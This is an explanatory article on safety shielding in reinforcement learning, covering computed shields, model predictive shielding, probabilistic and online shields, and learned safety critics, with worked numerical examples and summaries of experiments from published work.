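# Safety shielding in reinforcement learning: a task policy overridden by a separate safety critic

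## Why give safety to a separate policy?

Safety shielding is an approach to safe reinforcement learning in which one policy pursues a task and a separate component checks each action before it takes effect. The component lets acceptable actions through unchanged and replaces dangerous ones. It may be a program that engineers compute from a model of the environment, a neural network that estimates danger from past experience, or a human supervisor. The idea comes from control engineering, where designers have long paired a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that they trust.

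### Learning from mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions by trying them out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setting. An agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and an observation of its current state. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that usually aims for the highest expected reward.

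The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so later rewards count for less. A policy's value function gives the average return from following that policy, starting from each state.

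In a toy example, a robot at a fork must choose one of three routes. Each trip is a single decision, so the return is just that decision's reward.

| Route | What happens | Expected return | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | reward 10 with probability 0.9, a fall and reward 0 otherwise | 9 | 0.1 |
| Bridge | reward 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Path | reward 6 | 6 | 0 |

A learner that maximises expected return chooses the ledge and falls on one trip in ten. That is the right choice if a fall only wastes a trip, but if a fall destroys the robot, the designer wants the bridge, and the reward does not reflect this. The bridge is the best safe choice, and its expected return is 1 lower than the ledge's. This loss comes from the safety requirement itself, whatever method enforces it.

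The robot has to learn the table by exploring, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In ten trips along the ledge, it has about a 65% chance of falling at least once. In the other 35% of cases, it sees ten successes, rates the ledge at the full 10, and learns nothing about the danger.

A simulator can be restarted after a fall, but a mistake on hardware can be much harder to recover from. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back, and the robot collects no experience until then. Some errors can't be undone at all. The danger also continues after training. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent making the best decisions its current knowledge allows is not guaranteed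 to avoid unsafe ones.

### Safety inside the objective

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for failure from the reward. With a penalty c for each fall, the ledge is worth 9 − 0.1c. At c = 5 the ledge is worth 8.5, which is still more than the bridge. The bridge is worth more only when c exceeds 10. The designer can work out this threshold here because the table gives the odds, but on a real robot nobody knows the odds beforehand. Doubling all the rewards also raises the threshold to 20. Finally, the learner has to fall before it can receive the penalty.

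A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function, separate from the reward, and a budget. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a version in which the cost is 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else, and a failure ends the episode. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the probability of failure.

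Many algorithms for this problem put the constraint back into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. They maximise the return minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. The algorithm raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it while the policy is under budget, so in effect it searches for the penalty that the designer would otherwise have had to guess.

Suppose the designer of the fork robot allows a 5% chance of falling. If the policy takes the ledge with probability p and the bridge otherwise, the expected return is 8 + p and the chance of a fall is 0.1p. The highest p within the limit is therefore 0.5, which gives a return of 8.5. The multiplier that supports this solution is 10, where the two routes tie. The ledge is always better with a smaller multiplier, and the bridge with a larger one.

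This is a correct solution to the problem as posed, and over a thousand trips the robot falls about fifty times. The budget limits the average over runs, so it doesn't rule out a fall on any particular run. With a budget of 0.001, the robot still takes the ledge on one trip in a hundred and falls about once in a thousand trips. Oh et al. (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to CMDPs for this reason: a policy can satisfy the budget while rare, catastrophic failures still occur on individual runs. They set up a different problem, the safety-critical MDP, in which the probability of ever entering a failure state must be exactly zero, and note that it corresponds to a CMDP with a budget of zero. That budget excludes the ledge, but an algorithm that raises λ in response to measured falls can't do so until the robot has fallen.

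Whether a probabilistic safety limit is enough depends on the stakes. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, think one is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things if it does so rarely enough. They are much warier of one for cars, because the events that matter most are so improbable that a statistical assessment can miss them. A car may fail every time in some unusual condition and still look safe on average.

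### What separation buys

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that any method that optimises task and safety together faces a conflict. Learning a task requires wide exploration, while avoiding failure requires narrow exploration, so a single policy doing both can perform worse at the task. When a method uses a Lagrange multiplier, for example, the objective shifts each time λ changes. With separate policies, the task policy only maximises return and the safety policy minimises the risk of failure, so each can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

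In tests on six simulated domains, the two-policy method traded task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the best of five earlier methods that optimise jointly or shape the reward. On a physical robot, it was about 3 times more efficient. The method also uses data on past violations, supplied before the task policy starts to learn, so these figures do not measure the effect of the split alone.

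A separate safety policy also does not need information about the task. A robot must avoid falling off a ledge whether it is carrying parcels or taking photographs. Koenighofer and colleagues make the safety specification independent of the learning objective, so engineers can leave out of the model every feature irrelevant to safety. In their example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, those features include the temperature and the drone's destination. The resulting model can be small enough for an exact computation even when computing the best delivery policy is infeasible. Because the model omits the destination, the same safety check can be reused for other deliveries.

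The argument that carries the most weight with engineers is that a separate safety mechanism can be easier to verify than the task policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) addresses fields such as commercial aviation, where the strictest rules apply to any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to show that a large neural network meets such a standard while it is still changing. A monitor, a switch and a simple backup manoeuvre are easier to verify. The work does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when someone replaces that controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. The argument is strongest for checkers that engineers compute or write by hand. It is weaker for a learned safety critic, a network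 that scores how likely an action is to lead to failure, because the critic is also trained on data and has many of the same verification problems.

In theory, giving safety to a separate policy does not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists for any system with known bounds on its uncertainty. It overrides only those actions after which safety could no longer be guaranteed, and a task policy that ignores safety can still reach the best performance available to any safe policy. But they also say that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. Real filters either allow some unsafe actions or block some safe ones, and a conservative filter, which rejects many harmless actions, can make a machine useless. They recall that early self-driving prototypes would give up on merging into a moderately busy highway and take the off-ramp instead.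 Researchers disagree about whether overriding also slows learning.

### Propose, check, execute or replace

At run time, all these systems repeat the same loop. The task policy observes the state s and proposes an action a, and the checker evaluates the pair (s, a). If the action passes, the environment receives a. If it fails, the safety policy replaces it with a different action, and the step is called an intervention, or override. The environment then returns a reward and a new state.

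Thananjeyan and colleagues give the check its simplest learned form. Their safety critic Q_risk(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of a future failure after taking a in s, and a risk threshold ε decides the matter:

- if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε, execute the proposed action a;
- if Q_risk(s, a) > ε, execute an action from the safety policy.

At the fork, an accurate critic gives the ledge a score of 0.1 and the other routes 0. A threshold of 0.05 blocks the ledge, while a threshold of 0.2 allows it. If the ledge is blocked, the safety policy chooses the route. The trip earns 8 if it sends the robot over the bridge but only 6 if it sends the robot along the path, even though the two routes are equally safe.

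The check has to cover more than the next step. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but the driver cannot stop it in time. For a vehicle that can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, the highest safe speed at a distance of x metres from the wall is √(2x) metres per second. At 8 metres, the limit is 4 metres per second. A vehicle doing 5 metres per second at that distance is still intact, but it has already left the safe set, which is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. A sound filter blocks any action that would take the system out of this set. Every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the system inside it, so the filter will have a safe action available at every later step.

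In a variant that Koenighofer and colleagues call pre-shielding, the check comes first, and the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. They call the propose-and-replace order post-shielding. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing learning algorithm because it does not require changing how the algorithm selects actions.

### From factory upgrades to learned policies

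The arrangement is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) worried about factories and defence systems whose owners did not dare to update their software. In one of their anecdotes, a research department finds a change that improves a plant's yield and demonstrates it on a pilot line. The line manager blocks it because the technician who wrote the control code has left, and the last attempt to modify that code shut the whole process down.

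The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and go with the majority. Sha and colleagues noticed that such a system cannot be improved safely, because an upgrade to a minority of the copies is outvoted, however good it is, and a single bug in an upgrade to the majority brings down the system. Their Simplex architecture instead lets components behave differently as long as they all meet the same basic requirements, much as an oxygen mask can stand in for a pressurised cabin. It also separates safety specifications, which exclude states that bring damage or injury, from performance specifications such as response time. By 2001 Lui Sha was describing the idea as a switch between two controllers, one built for high assurance and the other for high performance. Crenshaw (2008) regards the result as a general technique for combining two algorithms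 so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Aerospace engineers developed the same pattern under the name of run-time assurance, and in one of its best-known successes a human played the role of the task policy. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe the incident and report that the system's developers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system can prevent collisions only if pilots leave it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably be enough for pilots to switch it off.

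With several research communities building the same machine, the parts have collected several names.

| Source | Proposes the action | Checks it | Supplies the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | primary controller | monitor | backup controller |
| Hsu and colleagues | task policy | safety monitor | fallback policy |
| Koenighofer and colleagues | agent | shield | shield |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | task policy | safety critic | recovery policy |

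"Safety filter" is the broadest of these terms, covering any automatic process that monitors proposed actions and changes the unsafe ones. In the stricter usage, a shield is a filter with a formal guarantee, because its designers compute it from a model and a precise safety specification, often in temporal logic. Oh and colleagues distinguish the two by the kind of model, with designers building shields on simplified models with finitely many states and safety filters directly on the original problem, which is often continuous. Other writers use "shield" for any override during training. "Recovery policy" is narrower and refers only to the safety policy, which acts after a rejection.

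## How can a shield be computed from a model?

To compute a shield, a designer must supply a precise statement of what must never happen and a model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm can then work out which actions to forbid before the learner starts acting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the construction that later work usually starts from, and illustrates it with a hot-water tank, an example small enough to check the main results by hand.

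### Writing down the rules

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when its valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, an amount the controller cannot influence. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The task policy must learn to run the tank using little energy. The shield must keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, and must hold the valve in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

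Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. The rules are:

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100);
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that;
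- the same rule with "open" and "close" exchanged.

These are all safety specifications in the technical sense, because any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not one, because the drone might still arrive no matter how long it has been flying. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can support such a goal only indirectly, for example by stopping the drone from draining its battery on the way.

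### Turning the rules into a game

A standard translation turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. For the tank, the automaton must track the valve's position and how recently it changed. Any step that breaks a rule sends the automaton to an error state.

A second automaton, the abstraction, describes what the environment can do. It leaves out the heater's energy use and gives only the range of possible changes in level, without probabilities. The abstraction may be coarse and allow events that never occur in practice, but it must allow every sequence of events that can happen in the real tank. This lets a finite model represent an environment with infinitely many states.

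Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata into a game between the controller and the environment. Each state of the game pairs one state from each automaton. The controller opens or closes the valve, and the environment determines how the level changes. The controller loses if the run breaks a rule. It wins if the environment makes a move that the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the lost states into one and all the states won in this way into another, which leaves a game with 602 states.

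The next step is to compute the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. This is the safe set of the abstraction. Koenighofer and colleagues describe how to compute it by working backwards from failure. The algorithm starts with the set of states that break a rule, then repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever action the controller takes, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. When no more states can be added, the states outside the set form the winning region. The computation time grows linearly with the size of the game.

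When the valve is open, the level in the tank can rise by at most 2 litres a second, and it must stay below 100 litres.

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest level at which overflow is impossible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 |
| 3 | 93 |

Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, so the shield forbids it above level 93. A checker that looked only one step ahead would approve opening the valve at 94, because the level can reach at most 96 in the next second. A second later it could be 98, and the controller would have to choose between letting the tank overflow and closing the valve too early. The shield avoids this by forbidding the action while the controller can still safely leave the valve closed.

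The same reasoning gives the lower limit. With the valve closed, the level can fall by 1 litre a second for three seconds, so the controller may close the valve only at level 4 or above. When the tank runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

While the system runs, the shield tracks the current state of the game and permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region.

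### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that every run the environment, learner and shield can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. This holds because the winning region is a safe set, so a run that starts there always has an action that keeps it there.

Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues show that for every blocked action, there is an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, where taking the action creates a chance of a later violation that no policy can remove. The actual environment could be this one, so the shield has to block the action.

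This makes interference minimal only for a given abstraction. Suppose the tank's pump never delivers more than 1.2 litres a second. Three seconds of inflow then add at most 3.6 litres, so opening the valve at level 96 is safe. A shield computed for inflows of up to 2 litres a second still blocks opening the valve at levels 94, 95 and 96. It satisfies the definition of minimum interference, but it blocks safe actions because the model overestimates the maximum inflow.

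### A list of safe actions or a correction

The same winning region can be used to build either a pre-shield, which lists the safe actions, or a post-shield, which corrects unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

A pre-shield in effect gives the learner a new Markov decision process without the unsafe actions. The learner still chooses among the safe actions, but its algorithm has to accept a changing list of options. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have "masked" versions that do this. A post-shield can also protect a policy that has finished training. Its corrections are less arbitrary if the learner submits a ranking of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield picks an action itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. Designers also have to decide what reward a rejected action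 receives.

Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with either shield, as long as the shield's way of choosing replacement actions stays fixed. The argument treats the shield and the environment as one larger decision process, and it generally requires the learner to see the shield's state. At level 50, for example, the shield lets the controller close a valve that has been open for a minute but not one that opened a second ago. A learner that sees only the level can't tell these situations apart. A post-shield still protects such a learner, but the convergence argument no longer applies.

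### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task, using an ordinary desktop processor.

| Task | What the shield enforced | Synthesis time | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | no crashes, at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, best path found in one configuration |
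| Simulated car | no crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest (Atari game) | surface before oxygen runs out, don't surface early without divers | not given | no violations, performance unchanged |
| Water tank | the rules above | under 1 s | same final policy, reached sooner |

In the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for the ones that the shield rejected. With a single proposed action, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path. In the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried a large penalty in place of a shield, and that learner never reached the maximum reward. However, the grid experiments favour the shield because the shields used exact models of the grids, and because each correction let the learner update its estimates for several actions at once, which may account for some of the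 extra speed.

The car had to drive clockwise around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. Its shield needed only very coarse input, namely which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

Of these tests, Seaquest best shows what a shield can't do. The player steers a submarine, collects divers and avoids or destroys enemies. The two safety rules concern oxygen and surfacing, so the shield didn't help with the enemies, and the shielded learner scored about as well as the unshielded one. The learner saw only the screen, but the shield relied on inputs taken directly from the simulator's internal state, a source that a robot with a camera doesn't have.

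### Shields that accept some risk

If the environment can force a failure from every state, the winning region is empty and no absolute shield exists. Treating every sensor as if it might fail at the worst moment often has this effect. Probabilistic shields replace the all-or-nothing question with a number. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in state s as

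risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of failure within the remaining h − 1 steps that any policy can achieve from s′. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where failure is avoidable, and with probability 0.1 to one where even the safest policy fails half the time. Its risk is 0.05. The shield allows the action if this doesn't exceed the risk threshold. The number plays the same role as the score from a learned safety critic, but here a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a formula, computes it from known probabilities. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) came from a model checker called Storm, and one of them kept a PAC-MAN player away from ghosts.

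The horizon h is usually finite. If a machine has an unavoidable 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, it has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps. Over an unlimited run it is certain to fail, so every action would be rated equally unsafe. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

A threshold at each step doesn't limit the risk of the whole run, as Koenighofer and colleagues show with a small example. The designer wants the chance of failure within four steps to stay at or below 0.1. Action A is safe, but taking action B more than once would exceed the limit. The shield allows B at the first step because the learner could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. It allows B at each later step for the same reason. If B carries a risk of 0.08, for example, a learner that takes it four times has about a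 28% chance of failing.

Designers could instead make the shield count risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and penalize the learner for dangers it has survived. They could also ban B outright, but in other environments a rule that strict leaves no permitted action. Koenighofer and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee. A probabilistic shield therefore ensures that the learner can still meet the limit after each action, but whether it does depends on its later actions.

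Some tolerance for risk can improve performance. In one of Koenighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, a drone delivers a package among buildings while wind has a 5% chance of displacing it at each step. An unshielded learner chose the shortest and narrowest route. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

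### Computing the shield during the run

Computing an ordinary shield means assessing every combination of state and action in advance. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features in the model, and most of them never arise. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a service robot in a factory, where transporters share corridors too narrow for two machines. The robot chooses a direction only at junctions. While it drives down a corridor, a computer can assess the options at the next junction, taking into account all the places the transporters might have reached by then.

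The extended study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), applies this to a two-player version of Snake. Each time the learner's snake enters a corridor, the program builds a small model of the states reachable within a fixed number of steps and calculates the collision risk of each exit. The program can use a relative threshold δ, allowing an exit if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest exit. With δ = 0.5, the snake may take an exit up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest exit is always allowed, so the shield always leaves the snake a move. If the rival snake commits to a corridor early enough, the program recalculates the risks with less uncertainty.

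Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, and looking 20 steps ahead took at most about 3 seconds. Könighofer and colleagues cite an offline shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute and looked only 10 steps ahead. That shield is computed once for every situation, whereas the online computation is repeated at each decision. In 100 games after training, the shielded agent won 96 and the unshielded agent 54. The shield remained active during these games, so the difference reflects both what the agent had learned and what the shield prevented during play.

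In online shielding, computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. The computation is not guaranteed to finish before the next decision, so the agent must be able to wait safely. The method therefore suits a slow factory robot better than a car on a motorway. A short horizon reduces computation, but it can let the agent enter a state that leaves it with only dangerous options a few steps later.

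### Simulating an escape

Many robots have continuous positions and speeds, so solving a complete game over their states is infeasible. Model predictive shielding avoids computing the safe set by checking whether one particular safety policy, usually called the backup policy, could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) assumes a known model, a backup policy, and an invariant set of states from which the backup policy is safe forever. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can safely bring the system into the invariant set within N steps.

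At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It uses the model to predict the state after the proposed action.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that predicted state for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without a failure, the shield executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action from the present state.

The vehicle in the earlier example can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Its backup policy is full braking, and its invariant states are those in which it is stationary. Suppose it is travelling at 4 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, and the task policy proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared for one second. That would leave it 15.5 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 12.5 metres, so the shield accepts the action. If the vehicle were 10 metres from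 the wall at the same speed, the action would leave only 5.5 metres, so the shield would brake instead, and the vehicle could stop 2 metres short of the wall.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) restates the safety argument, which is by induction. From a recoverable state, either the proposed action or the backup policy leads to another recoverable state. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe.

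The drawback is that safety depends on the quality of one backup policy. A vehicle that could steer around the wall might be safe at speeds from which it can't stop, but a shield whose only backup is braking will reject those speeds. Könighofer and colleagues add that handing control to a fixed policy interferes with the learner more than letting it choose among all the safe actions. Banerjee and colleagues use a planner to find recovery actions that also help with the task.

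The basic method also needs to predict the next state exactly. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, extend it to environments with random disturbances. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), the whole family of methods still needs a description of the safe states in which the backup plan can end. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes the need for known dynamics, but it still takes a linear backup policy and its invariant set as given.

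### A handwritten list instead of a model

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, consider all this preparation too laborious. Instead, the user lists actions that are either unsafe or certain to be useless in particular situations, and the shield blocks them. For CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the list has two entries, one for each side. If the pole leans more than 3 degrees and is still falling, the learner may not push the cart away from the direction of the fall, and the shield replaces any such push with the opposite one. With this list, the learner mastered the task in about 200 episodes, while the same kind of learner without a shield had not done so after 500. In a lane-keeping simulation, the learner reached a good policy in 40 episodes with a similar list. In the video game FlappyBird the gain was smaller, with 1,550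 episodes needed with the shield and 1,750 without it.

The method also did better than a precomputed shield in the style of Alshiekh and colleagues, but the CartPole comparison was uneven. The precomputed shield was given rules only about the pole's angle, so it couldn't enforce the limit on how far the cart may move from the centre, and exceeding that limit also ends an episode.

The list lacks two advantages of a computed shield. It doesn't account for the later effects of an action, so a vehicle that takes only permitted actions can still build up too much momentum to stay on the road. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their analysis to deterministic environments. The list also mixes safety with usefulness, so the user may have to rewrite it when the task changes.

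### Shielding tools in 2026

Pranger and Könighofer say that researchers have rarely applied shielding in reinforcement learning because shield synthesis required knowledge of formal methods, a specialised modelling language and custom code to connect the result to a learning program. Their Python library, TempestPy, handles the connection. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold, such as a risk of at most 0.05 of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The user also writes a function that translates the learner's observations into states of the model. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield.

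If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield permits only the least risky ones. For a post-shield, the user chooses how to select the replacement action. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, or the safe action that the learner rates most highly.

Pranger and Könighofer extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles and hostile agents. Their version, MiniGridSafe, generates the formal model automatically so that users don't have to build it themselves. They tested it in two environments and averaged the results over five training runs.

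In the first task, the learner crosses slippery ground beside lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it earned high rewards early in training and slipped into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the second task, the learner has to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. The shield assumed the worst about the opponent and used a threshold of zero. The shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid being caught.

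These results show that the tools work when the model is right, which MiniGridSafe guarantees by generating the model from the environment. They don't test building a faithful model of an environment that didn't come with one, which Pranger and Könighofer call a formidable challenge. TempestPy also stores every state of the model explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

### When the model is wrong

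Every guarantee in this section depends on the model. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. If the model labels a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the system enter it. Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for some model as the main drawback of their method, but an unavoidable one, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe in which states.

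The guarantee can fail if the tank does not behave as modelled. Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2. The shield permits opening at level 93, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102 litres. After the first second, the level has risen further than the abstraction allows. Under the rules of the game, this means the controller has won, so the shield now permits every action. Koenighofer and colleagues advise designers to prepare a fallback for runs that leave the winning region, but this run never formally leaves it. Designers therefore need a separate check that the environment still behaves as the model predicts.

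## How does a safety critic learn which actions are dangerous?

When nobody can write an accurate model of the environment, a designer can train a safety critic on experience instead. The designer only has to recognise a failure when it happens, and the critic, a neural network, learns to predict which actions lead to one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, point out that it is easy to tell when a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but hard to specify beforehand every condition that leads to these failures.

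### Estimating the chance of failure

The critic's score Q(s, a) is the discounted probability that the machine will fail at some point after taking action a in state s. It obeys a recursion:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, the machine's action there is a′, and E is the average over their possible values. Designers set the discount factor γ separately from the one for task reward. A failure state scores 1 and ends the episode, so the factor (1 − c) removes any later score. In any other state, the score is γ times the average score at the next step. An episode can contain at most one failure, so with γ = 1 the score is the probability of failure.

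At the fork from the first section, taking the ledge leads to a fall with probability 0.1 and to safe ground otherwise. It scores 0.1 with γ = 1 and 0.09 with γ = 0.9. One step before the fork, with γ = 0.9, walking forward scores 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 if the robot will then take the ledge, and 0 if an override will stop it from doing so.

Nobody gives the network these odds. The training program stores what the robot did and what happened next, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

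(Q(s, a) − [c + (1 − c) · γ · Q̄(s′, a′)])².

The expression in square brackets is the target. Q̄ is an older copy of the network, used so that the target doesn't move every time the network changes. Squared error is useful here because the average of a set of targets minimises it. Suppose the robot takes the ledge ten times and falls once. With γ = 0.9, one target is 0.9 and nine are 0, so the best score is their average, 0.09. If the robot doesn't fall in any of the ten attempts, all the targets are 0 and the critic's score for the ledge is 0, which means perfectly safe.

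Discounting lowers the risk score of distant failures. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and a risk threshold of 0.1 as their default settings. With these settings, a failure certain to happen in six steps scores 0.12 and is blocked, but one certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.08 and passes. The filter therefore works only if six steps are enough to avoid the failure. Discounting also loosens the threshold for immediate failures, since an action with a 12% chance of failure at the next step scores 0.084 and passes.

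### Which policy comes next?

The score in the recursion depends on the next action, a′, so the designer has to decide which policy supplies the machine's later actions.

One candidate is the task policy without any overrides. At the step before the fork, this gives the score of 0.081. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would then stop the robot from reaching the fork, even though the same filter would have blocked the ledge and allowed the bridge once the robot got there. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the problem is worse when the critic learns from all the stored experience, which includes random actions from early training. The critic can then rate a cautious action as dangerous because reckless actions came after it.

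The designer could instead assume that the safety policy takes over after the current step. The score then measures whether the machine could still escape. This is a sensible way to judge a single action, but it has the same weakness as the probabilistic shields in the previous section. The machine does not actually retreat, so it can take the same small risk at every step.

Suppose a machine runs for 100 steps, and at each one it can either work, with a 0.01 chance of failure, or wait, with none. The filter blocks any action whose risk score exceeds 0.05. If the critic scores each action as though the machine will only wait afterward, working always scores 0.01, and the filter always allows it. But if the machine works at all 100 steps and the risks are independent, its chance of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

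The gap closes if the critic evaluates the task policy together with its overrides. With five steps left, working through to the end carries a 4.9% risk of failure, so the filter allows it. With six steps left, starting work would bring the total to 5.9%, so the filter blocks it. The machine therefore waits for 95 steps and works for the last five, and its chance of failure over the whole run is 4.9%. No policy could work for longer and keep the total under 5%.

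More generally, the probability that a run ends in failure stays within the threshold if γ = 1, an acceptable action is available at the start and the critic is correct. The score of the first executed action is, by definition, the probability that the rest of the run ends in failure, and the filter allows that action only if its score is within the threshold. In the example, the critic must also take the number of remaining steps as an input.

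A safety critic is hard to train when its scores depend on which actions the filter blocks, because the filter blocks actions based on those same scores. In practice, designers train the critic and the filter together and hope that they converge.

### Practising on one task before learning another

Srinivasan and colleagues built their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), around this circular definition. A critic also needs failures to learn from, so they first let the robot fail somewhere harmless. They suggest using a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a session with a human present, or records of past accidents.

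During pre-training, the robot learns an easier task while the critic learns to predict failures. The task policy's learning algorithm rewards varied behaviour, which produces a wide range of mistakes. Training also favours actions that the critic scores just below the threshold, because those are the most useful for locating the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

The robot then starts on a harder task with the critic in place. At each step, the program samples several actions from the task policy, discards those with too high a risk score, and picks among the rest, favouring those the task policy makes more likely. If every sampled action scores too high, it executes the least risky one. SQRL therefore has no separately trained safety policy, unlike the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues. The learner also receives a penalty for preferring risky actions, and a Lagrange multiplier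 sets the size of that penalty.

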